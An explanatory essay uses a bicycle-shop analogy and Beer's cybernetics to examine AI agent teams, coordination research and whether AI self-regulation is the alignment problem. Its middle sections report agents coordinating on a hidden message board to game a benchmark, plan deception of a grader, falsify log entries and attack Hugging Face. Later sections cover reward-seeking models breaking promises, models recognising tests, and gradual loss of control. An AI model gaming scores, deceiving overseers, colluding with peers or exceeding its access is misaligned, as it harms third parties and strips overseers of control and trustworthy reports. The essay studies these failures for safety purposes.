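A more direct test is to switch the monitor off in randomly chosen weeks, without telling the groups, and compare how many promises they break with it on and with it off. If the number stays the same, the monitor is probably not worth keeping for ordinary faults. A monitor for rare disasters might catch nothing for a year and still be valuable, so the owner should test it by planting a few forged invoices and counting how many it finds.

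## What teams of AI agents show about autonomy and coordination

The shop's owner can compare two ways of running the same agents by switching a monitor off in randomly chosen weeks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with whole teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same, and varied only the AI model and how the agents worked together.

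They compared five structures. One is a single agent working alone. In an independent team, several agents work on the task without contact, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent divides up the task, checks the members' work and combines it. A decentralised team has no lead agent, and its members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but its members can also talk to each other directly.

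The bicycle shop is centralised. Nobody directs the members of an independent or a decentralised team, but only members of a decentralised team can correct one another. Comparing these two structures shows the value of direct contact between units.

### When a team helps

The experiments covered six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets.

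| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |

On the sixth set, which involved typing commands at a computer terminal, a lead agent lowered the success rate from 34 to 28 per cent. Across all tasks and team types, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3 per cent).

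Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at the company's operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the object. The messages between them used computing that the task needed. The shop's owner might likewise find that a team helps with a survey of forty suppliers but not with a single refund.

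Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower the success rate once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This was their most robust statistical result, although decentralised teams still gained a little on office tasks. It fits the earlier argument that a checking layer helps less as the units below it improve. The 45 per cent figure may not hold for today's models, since the study's strongest models date from 2025.

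The lead agent made less difference than one might expect. Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on three of the five tasks in the table and worse on two. Independent teams did worst on all five. Lack of contact between agents hurt these teams more than lack of a lead agent. The comparison is somewhat harsh on independent teams because the researchers deliberately did not allow even a majority vote on their answers.

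### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' records how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent counted as 1. The figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. They attributed the lowest figure, for centralised teams, to the lead agent, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

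On average, single agents failed at 53 per cent of tasks and independent teams at 63 per cent, or about 1.2 times as many, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. The measure behind that figure also did not predict success once Kim and colleagues allowed for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency. A lead agent seems to limit the spread of errors, but this evidence does not show that it prevents many failures.

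Agents failed to use facts they had already established at a rate of 24 per cent in independent teams, 11 per cent in decentralised ones and 8 per cent in centralised ones. Errors caused by coordination, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of about 2 per cent in centralised teams and 3 per cent in decentralised ones, but 12 per cent in hybrid ones. Agents in hybrid teams probably had trouble reconciling the lead agent's instructions with what other agents told them.

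A further test, on web searches only, mixed stronger and weaker models in the same team. For all three companies' models, centralised teams did better when a weak lead agent directed strong members than when a strong lead agent directed weak ones. This supports Beer's view that the units closest to the work need most of the capacity to deal with it.

### What coordination costs

A single agent took about 7 turns to complete a task, while a centralised or decentralised team took 26 to 28 and a hybrid team took 44. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Extending the trend to ten agents gives about 157 turns, so under a fixed budget each agent would have very little left for its own reasoning. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven and worse with more.

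*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point for teams that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This result measures only token use, so it does not show that eight agents build the best application.

Companies that sell agents are more enthusiastic about teams. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic described its own team, in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search at the same time. According to ZenML's summary, *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal tests. But the system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary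 chat, and token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

Much of the gain may therefore come from spending more rather than dividing the work. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same budget, as Kim and colleagues did. The company's result still matters to an owner who can afford the expense, because a team may be a practical way to spend a large budget on one question.

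These studies measure task success, not alignment, so a team could count as successful even if it raised its score by a method its owner would forbid. Finding out how units use the freedom to talk to one another requires looking at what they talk about.

### The foremen and their private channel

Beer watched foremen coordinate without being told to, by exchanging news over tea. Their departments passed materials back and forth under a plan the managers had agreed, and reporting every change through the official channels would have overloaded them.

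In Beer's account, the foremen could adjust their work to what they heard, but they had "neither the knowledge nor the opportunity" to reshape the plan on purpose. Their conversations kept the works stable because the foremen accepted its goals. Beer did not regard these conversations as a rival chain of command.

Beer feared that automation would end this contact, because computers do not "just happen" to learn to shout to each other. He had also seen the opposite problem, a link that survived an attempt to remove it. After one office introduced a new production control system, some of the men in charge of small groups of machines didn't trust it, so they kept private notebooks and ran their machines from those.

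### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI developed the trick by themselves. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of test software through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a message board to ask for help. Three hours after its first post, 53 agents had sent more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had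 sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into anything. But they expected a grader to read their records and reject any string obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the following days trying to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the strings alone would have earned a perfect score.

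This search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to break into its systems, and about 700 eventually took part. METR inferred that they mainly wanted clues about how the scoring worked. They seem to have cared less about stealing answers, since many were already confident that their tasks had no proper answer. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers.

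Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI deactivated the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. It also reported that agents got further into its systems after 13 July, but the investigation didn't cover that activity.

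The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted wider inquiries into whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. Neither question was answered during the six days at OpenAI.

The numbers in this account are more reliable than the motives it describes. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

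### An organisation nobody designed

A message board with 1,200 agents kept working, though it should have been overwhelmed by messages if the trend in Kim and colleagues' small teams had continued. One reason is that not every agent talked to every other. When the main list of messages grew too long, one agent set up a mailbox for replies to itself, and others copied the idea. In Beer's terms, they attenuated the variety each had to handle.

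Some agents also became managers. One of them sent hundreds of assignments and wrote in its reasoning that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything". In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this agent, directly or through others.

The agents also developed rules for shared property. They posted "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to stop a plan, and they named an owner for some files. Once, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar case and announced a countdown. No one vetoed the plan, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

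These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none did. Other agents overwrote each other's work. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically, but at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. During the period under investigation, the group never achieved its main aim of fooling the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

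The board closely resembled Beer's model, with operational work, rules to prevent collisions, managers who assigned tasks and research into the outside world. But as with the other mappings, anyone who looks for such functions can find them almost anywhere. The better evidence is that work on the board could pass from one agent to another. The board's founder gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the new agent became one of the board's key coordinators.

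### One agent and many

OpenAI might not have predicted this by testing agents one at a time. If an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a forbidden project, there is an 82 per cent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that 200 separate tests would never show it. But if 1,000 such agents run independently, the chance that at least one starts the project is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the others readily join a project that one has started, hundreds may soon be doing something that hardly any would have started alone.

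The attack followed roughly this pattern. A single agent found the credentials and the first way in. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent then joined. A test of individual agents would have to measure how readily an agent joins an attack as well as how often it starts one.

Membership also changed what some agents were willing to risk. Several risked their own chance of passing to run experiments that would give the others information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. But the agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own at the last minute because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit to the group.

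The agents sometimes followed the board's rules instead of OpenAI's. One agent that had obtained credentials for another company's service noted that there were no holds on them and that the board did not prohibit their use. It took its peers' lack of objection as permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes another agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part, though the others continued.

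None of this proves that being in a group made the agents less aligned. Many were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so the group may mainly have made them more capable. Tens of thousands of agents were running, but METR analysed only those that had used the board, and the ones that never found it might have behaved better or worse. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which could explain why they readily accepted assignments.

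A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give the same impossible tasks to agents working alone, agents with a shared board, and agents whose board already contained a forbidden proposal. If the agents working alone tried to cheat just as often, the cause would be in the individual agents. If they tried less often, contact between agents would be part of the cause. The shop's owner could run a small version by setting an impossible sales target and comparing how many false delivery promises her agents made with and without a shared channel.

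### Autonomy, cohesion or coordination

Beer let a division do what it liked as long as it worked within the intention of the whole, fit into System Two's coordination and submitted to System Three's control. OpenAI's agents abandoned the intention of the whole when they stopped trying to solve the tasks and tried to deceive the scorer instead. They also weakened the means of control, since about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries that the agents made as tests.

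Too much autonomy is only part of the explanation. The rules gave the agents very little, with one task, one permitted method and no contact with each other, but the agents went beyond those limits. More prohibitions would have achieved nothing without enforcement. Smaller budgets might have helped, because the largest projects depended on agents that could run for days.

A lack of coordination from above explains even less. A shared calendar helps units whose aims are compatible with the owner's, but these agents would have used better coordination to attack more effectively. They lacked accurate information from above. If they had known that nobody would read their records, they might have submitted their stolen strings and stopped, which would still have been cheating but would probably have spared Hugging Face. Without the impossible tasks, they would have had much less reason to cheat.

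The evidence best fits cohesion among the units against the whole. The agents shared work, accepted one another's rules and took risks for the group to pursue an aim that OpenAI had not set. Beer's foremen were just as independent of the official channels, but their conversations served the managers' plan. The two cases differed in what the units were trying to achieve together, and counting messages or layers would not reveal that difference.

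Somebody would have had to read the messages. OpenAI got a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. It investigated, paused some tests, fixed a weakness and wiped an earlier message board. But the agents still had a reason to use such a channel, and they began again within about a day of OpenAI restarting the tests on 7 July.

An audit of the agents' work could have found the new board. If 20,000 agents were running, the 1,200 on the board were 6 per cent of them, and a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. But some transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI would have had to do most of the reading, with the same kinds of errors that the investigators encountered. METR was not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, so its report does not establish how much auditing took place at the time.

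After such an incident, an owner may want to cut all contact between her agents. Beer had watched firms respond to trouble by centralising everything, find that this did not work, and then decentralise until they risked breaking up. Isolating the agents could also make their work worse, as the poor results of the independent teams suggest. The shop's owner could instead let the German, French and Spanish groups write to each other on a channel where an auditor regularly reads a sample of whole conversations. The auditor would also have to look for messages elsewhere, because agents may start a second, private channel, just as some of Beer's machine hands kept their own notebooks.

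## Whether leaving AI units to regulate themselves is the alignment problem

An auditor who reads the groups' messages learns how they settled past cases, but the owner also depends on how they will settle new ones. Suppose the German group has one pair of brake pads left for a 1987 frame. A collector offers twice the price, while another customer needs the pads to ride to work. The owner has no rule for this, so the group needs some criterion for weighing a larger profit against keeping an old bicycle on the road.

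Cases like this make it tempting to say that leaving AI units to regulate themselves simply is the alignment problem. The argument has five premises:

1. Overseers cannot settle most of the cases that AI units meet.
2. The units must therefore settle them.
3. To settle a case that nobody foresaw, a unit needs criteria of its own.
4. Overseers cannot check those criteria across all the cases the unit may meet.
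5. Making those criteria right is what alignment means.

Even if all five are true, they show only that giving units discretion raises an alignment problem, not that it is the alignment problem. If it were, units without discretion would never be misaligned, and aligning units would be the only safe way to give them discretion.

### The nearest theories

Beer's argument from variety supplies only the first two premises, and he died before AI alignment became a field. Fletcher and Khan imply something closer to the conclusion when they trace faults such as sycophancy to weak self-regulation, but they do not claim that alignment consists only of self-regulation.

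*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest to addressing this question. It examines agents that are part of the world they act on and are made of smaller parts. One problem it covers is robust delegation, in which an agent hands a task to a successor that may be more intelligent and needs that successor to keep pursuing the original goal. Another is subsystem alignment, which means keeping an agent's own parts from working against it or each other. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may create a subagent to make money. The subagent might then propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money.

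The shop's owner faces both problems with the German group, which must keep to her aims and not work against the French group. By Beer's principle of recursion, the lead agent faces the same problems one level down. But robust delegation is a wider problem than leaving cases to a unit, because it also covers the difficulty of stating what the delegator wants, which would remain even if the successor had no discretion.

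In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, to a contract with gaps. A contract that covered every combination of twenty yes-or-no facts would need more than a million clauses (2²⁰), and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Suppose a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. A human worker would walk round the vase even if the contract did not mention it, because law and custom supply the missing terms, but the robot has only its reward to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building AI systems that can fill such gaps from a community's norms, as people do.

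The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that game theory describes how agents on the same level interact, but that there is no comparably good mathematics for the relation between a composite agent, such as a firm, and the agents inside it. Such a theory could help to identify when the shop has overridden its groups' aims, or when the groups have redirected the shop toward their own. Kulveit calls it a missing piece of alignment, which is a weaker claim than saying that leaving AI units to regulate themselves is the alignment problem.

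### Cases that cannot wait

Overseers certainly cannot settle most cases if they have to judge them one at a time. But on favourable assumptions, the owner's rules could fully determine 90 per cent of her agents' decisions, so it is too strong to say that most cases cannot be settled. The argument holds without that claim, because the unit's criteria matter if even one important case is not covered by a rule, and no owner can be sure of avoiding such a case.

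A unit also doesn't have to settle every case that its overseers haven't settled, because it can often wait. The German group could hold the last brake pads for a day and ask the owner, with little harm to the shop. But if a supplier offers 400 pads to whoever replies within the hour, waiting amounts to refusing. Units therefore need criteria for cases that are both new and urgent, and a way to recognise them.

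### Where a unit's criteria come from

The group might choose the collector because its training left it with a preference for profit. It might instead try to predict what the owner would choose, much as the worker who walks round the vase knows what an employer would want. A group that predicts her choice has a criterion whose content comes from her. The premise that units need criteria "of their own" is true only if it allows for such borrowed criteria. Whether a unit's criteria are borrowed depends on its training.

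Training searches through many possible programs for one that scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) explains how this search may produce a program that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. The paper calls such a program a mesa-optimizer. The program's objective is whatever happened to give good scores in training, which may not be the one the trainers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead.

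Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks make mesa-optimizers more likely. Suppose training can spend a total effort P on a system that will meet N equally common kinds of situation. It spends x on a general ability to search for good actions, which improves performance in every situation by f(x). It divides the rest among ready-made responses, each useful in one situation only. Performance in each situation is then

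f(x) + (P − x)/N

The table shows the best choice of x if P is 100 and f(x) is 2√x, a function chosen only for illustration.

| Kinds of situation | Best effort on search | Performance with that effort | Performance with ready-made responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Search is hardly worth learning for one kind of situation, but with ten, all the effort should go into it. Another choice of f would change these numbers, but the best x would never fall as N rose, because ready-made responses become less useful while search helps in every situation. Variety therefore bears directly on alignment: the varied work that leads an owner to leave decisions to a unit also favours units that choose their actions by pursuing an objective.

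The argument does not show that the objective will be wrong. A system could search for whatever its owner would want, or it could rely on a large collection of habits and never search.

### What varied training favours

Recent work has looked at reward-seeking as an objective. Developers often improve models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores behaviour and high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

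*Physics of RL* studies when this habit spreads, using a simple mathematical model in which an AI can score well either by reasoning about the grader or by learning skills for the particular task. Both routes can eventually lead to perfect scores, so it matters which improves faster and how well each carries over to other tasks.

Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1 per cent of attempts, and this works better at first than relying on ordinary skills. On one kind of task, each round of training raises the odds of such reasoning by 10 per cent. After 20 rounds, ordinary skills have caught up and the growth stops, with the share at about 6 per cent. With 30 kinds of task, each passing on a tenth of its effect to every other, a round has the effect of 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 rounds, and the share reaches about 94 per cent after 20 rounds. This assumes that ordinary skills do not carry over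 between tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches the same qualitative result under the milder condition that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills.

Readers of the essay reasonably objected that reasoning about the grader takes effort that might be better spent on the task. They also pointed out that arithmetic carries over to many tasks but is not reward-seeking. A variety of tasks may therefore favour useful general skills just as much as unwanted habits.

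Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. The researchers tested the framework on several training pipelines and models, which gives it better support than a toy model would. However, predicting which strategies have an advantage does not show how far any particular company's training will go.

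Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds a reason to expect simple motives. A single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in more circumstances. A model that seeks high scores only to serve a hidden long-term aim needs an extra step of reasoning, which may fade if training never uses it. If so, training would be more likely to produce a unit that wants approval than one with a hidden aim, though neither would have the owner's aims.

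Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z)/w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the weight that selection gives to each case, w̄ is the average weight, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far w and z vary together. Suppose trainers reward replies that settle complaints. They do not reward flattery itself, but the 40 per cent of replies that contain it settle more complaints and so receive 1.2 times the weight of the others. The covariance is 0.048 and the average weight is 1.08, so the share of replies containing flattery rises by 4.4 percentage points to 44.4 per cent. If the advantage lasted for ten rounds, this share would reach about 80 per cent.

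The way a unit settles conflicts between goals can spread the same way. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) finds that when people copy and select agents by their behaviour, the trade-offs that persist are the ones the selection environment rewards. Suppose the owner's instructions put old bicycles before profit, but each month the lead agent replaces its least profitable group with a copy of the most profitable one. Groups that sell to the collector will then spread. The paper's experiments used only small neural networks, so they do not show how deployed language models learn such trade-offs.

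The same tendency to generalise can help developers. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits improved models' scores on dozens of alignment tests. The gains extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. The criteria that units acquire therefore depend heavily on what their training rewards, and varied training does not by itself make those criteria bad.

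### How far overseers can check the criteria

The owner cannot test a unit on every case it may meet, but she can learn a lot from a sample. Suppose she tests 3,000 random cases and finds no misjudgement. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of this result would be less than 5 per cent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). She can then be fairly confident that misjudgements are rarer than 1 in 1,000, as long as future cases resemble the sample and the unit behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

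Reward-seeking threatens the second condition. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows their intentions gives the same answers as one that follows the grader. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two, and more training won't favor one over the other, because both earn the same reward.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

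The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

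The late version was honest or dishonest depending on which it believed would be rewarded. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. Its choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become easier to influence. Training that explicitly taught another model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

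The finding may not hold for all reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so it does not refute the original result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on details of the model or its training.

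One difficulty with tests of this kind is that a model may recognise them. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because it might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and submitted the code that users preferred. OpenAI also observed models reasoning about tests in such elaborate ways that its researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. A model may also recognise such a test but wrongly conclude that it must follow every instruction to pass.

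The argument is therefore right that overseers cannot check a unit's criteria across all cases. But the o3 experiment shows that they can sometimes discover what a unit's choices depend on, and they learn more from this than from a long record of good behaviour.

The shop's owner could try something similar on a small scale. She could let one copy of the German group learn that the lead agent rewards sales and another that it rewards kept promises, while giving both the same instructions herself. If the first copy promised many more impossible dates than the second, she would know that the group's honesty depended on the lead agent's approval.

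### Misalignment without discretion

Suppose the owner replaces the German group with a program that has no choices to make. Her rule is that it must always offer the cheapest part that fits. It sells brake levers that last one winter, and many customers give up on their old bicycles. The owner doesn't want this result, even though the program followed her rule exactly.

Closer control would not help, because a lead agent that compared every sale with the rule would approve them all. The owner has to notice that the rule itself is wrong.

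Many researchers count this as misalignment as well as a case of bad instructions. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, choosing an objective that matches what people want, from inner alignment, getting the trained system to pursue that objective. The program fails at outer alignment. The premise that alignment means giving units the right criteria leaves out this failure, unless it also counts the criteria the owner writes herself. At most, leaving units to regulate themselves could be the same problem as inner alignment.

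The alignment problem does not depend on how much discretion an owner grants. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they made decisions that nobody had delegated to them. Reducing a unit's discretion on paper therefore may not reduce it in practice, and a misaligned unit with narrow authority can still do harm if it finds a way around its limits.

### Why employees' discretion is usually safe

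Employers also leave employees to settle cases that nobody foresaw, and they can't check an employee's criteria for every such case. The mechanic in Seville could decide who gets the last brake pads, and the owner probably wouldn't worry about it.

One reason is that she has a fair idea of what a mechanic wants, such as good pay, time off and the respect of other mechanics. Some of Beer's critics objected that people have free will and so do not fit his model. Beer replied that upbringing, and the roles people agree to play in a firm, also limit their variety. An AI unit has had no such upbringing, and its training may have given it motives nobody intended.

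The law also fills gaps and discourages abuse. A mechanic who steals may lose his job, his savings or his freedom. A court can make the AI unit's owner or developer pay, but it has no punishment that is sure to matter to the unit.

A single employee also has limited power. The mechanic can answer perhaps fifty messages a day, sleeps at night and needs other people's help for anything large. When an employee has great power and little supervision, the results can be terrible. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, brought down Barings Bank in 1995 with losses of more than £800 million. He was in charge of both making and settling trades, which helped him hide the losses.

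Finally, people are slower to copy than AI models. Suppose 1 in 100 people would steal from the shop, and the shop could survive up to ten thieves. If it hired 100 people at random, the expected number of thieves would be one, and the chance of more than ten would be less than one in ten million. If it instead ran 100 copies of one AI model that had a 1 per cent chance of being a thief, the expected number would still be one, but the chance of more than ten would be one in a hundred, because either all the copies would steal or none would.

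AI units also have advantages. The owner can read their complete logs, give the same case to a second copy, and test a proposed change before it reaches any customer. She can do none of this with the mechanic. The comparison therefore gives no general reason to allow AI units less discretion than people, but it shows that an owner would have to replace several protections she takes for granted when she employs people.

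A second argument against equating self-regulation with the alignment problem is that an owner can make a unit's discretion safe without aligning the unit. A clerk who would steal if he could get away with it has the wrong criteria, but a firm may still safely let him handle thousands of orders if he never touches cash and fears prison. A cap on the German group's orders similarly limits the owner's loss, whatever criteria the group follows.

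Safeguards like these work only while the unit cannot get round them. If a unit could defeat every audit, limit and off-switch, the owner could rely only on the unit's criteria. Safely leaving such a unit to regulate itself would be almost the same as aligning it. The two are still quite different for a group that can refund €50 and cannot change its own limits.

### Alignment as what makes discretion affordable

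The reverse view is that alignment allows an owner to grant more discretion, and that discretion itself is not the problem. Suppose a shop can afford to lose €500 a day to bad decisions, and each one costs €50. The owner can tolerate ten a day. She can therefore leave 1,000 cases a day to an AI group that misjudges one in 100, or 100,000 to a group that misjudges one in 10,000.

Leaving AI units to regulate themselves seems to be related to the alignment problem but distinct from it. A perfectly aligned and competent group could have far more discretion than today's groups and cause far less trouble, whereas if discretion were the alignment problem, solving it would mean removing the discretion. Similarly, a bank can safely lend more to an honest borrower, but the loan and the borrower's honesty are different things.

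Alignment is only part of what makes it acceptable to give a group discretion. A group may share the owner's goals and still misjudge one case in 100 because it does not understand old frames. The owner might fix that with better catalogues. If the group made errors at the same rate because its goal was to sell more parts, better catalogues could help it sell the wrong parts more convincingly.

The cost of a misjudgement also matters. If the average loss were €5 instead of €50, the owner could leave the less reliable group 10,000 cases a day without changing its criteria. Alignment becomes more important as the possible losses grow, because a limit that keeps every mistake small would also prevent the group from doing much of its work.

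Discretion and alignment also affect each other. An owner learns how a unit uses discretion partly by giving it some, so she might start with decisions she can reverse. But a reward-seeking unit, like the late version of o3, could earn wide authority by behaving well wherever it expected approval. And if developers prepare units for wide authority with more varied training, that training may change what the units pursue.

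### Expert juniors and reverse takeovers

Beer gave reasons for both confidence and caution about delegating to something more capable than oneself. In *Brain of the Firm*, he called the computer a moron, but thought its memory, speed and ability to handle thousands of variables at once entitled it to "an equal partnership" with people. He expected people and machines to merge in some way, and described the computer as "an extra lobe of the brain" that people could use.

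Beer thought managers would stay in command of computers that surpassed them, because managers already direct junior experts who know more than they do. A finance director who cannot check a tax specialist's reasoning still decides which questions to ask and what risks the firm will take, and she can get a second opinion or hire someone else.

The comparison is reassuring about capability but less so about motives. A tax specialist has a career to protect and a professional body to answer to, and most of what makes it safe to give employees discretion applies to her too. An AI unit that can choose its own steps and send payments is more like a subsidiary than like the computers Beer knew in 1972, which did neither.

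Beer was much less relaxed about subsidiaries. He warned of a reverse takeover bid, in which a subsidiary tries to take control of its parent, and said this could also happen when a firm gives an old subsidiary too much variety. He offered this as a lesson from experience and did not count how often it happens. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a subsidiary that keeps its own customers, suppliers and money has more ways to act than its parent has to respond.

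This could happen in the shop without any bid. Suppose the three groups together earn €100,000 a month before the shop's fixed costs of €60,000. The German group brings in €80,000 of this, and only it knows the German suppliers. If the owner switched it off, she would have €20,000 a month to cover €60,000 in fixed costs. She can still switch the group off but can't afford to, so in any serious disagreement the group's choice is likely to prevail.

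An owner could lose control of a group of AI units without the group having planned it. She might hand over one more task each month because the group does the work well, until nobody else can do any of it. She may never notice that she has lost control if the group is well aligned, but otherwise she will find out only once stopping it would ruin her.

Beer's two views fit together if command depends on keeping alternatives. The finance director can command her specialist because other specialists exist. The parent firm in a reverse takeover has given up its alternatives. Beer also held that a controller is part of the system it controls, not something a higher authority attaches from outside. On that view, the owner's ability to say no depends on how the whole shop works, including what the French and Spanish groups can do. If the French group had the German suppliers' details and could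 keep half of the German group's earnings after a shutdown, the shop would still take in €60,000 a month and just cover its costs.
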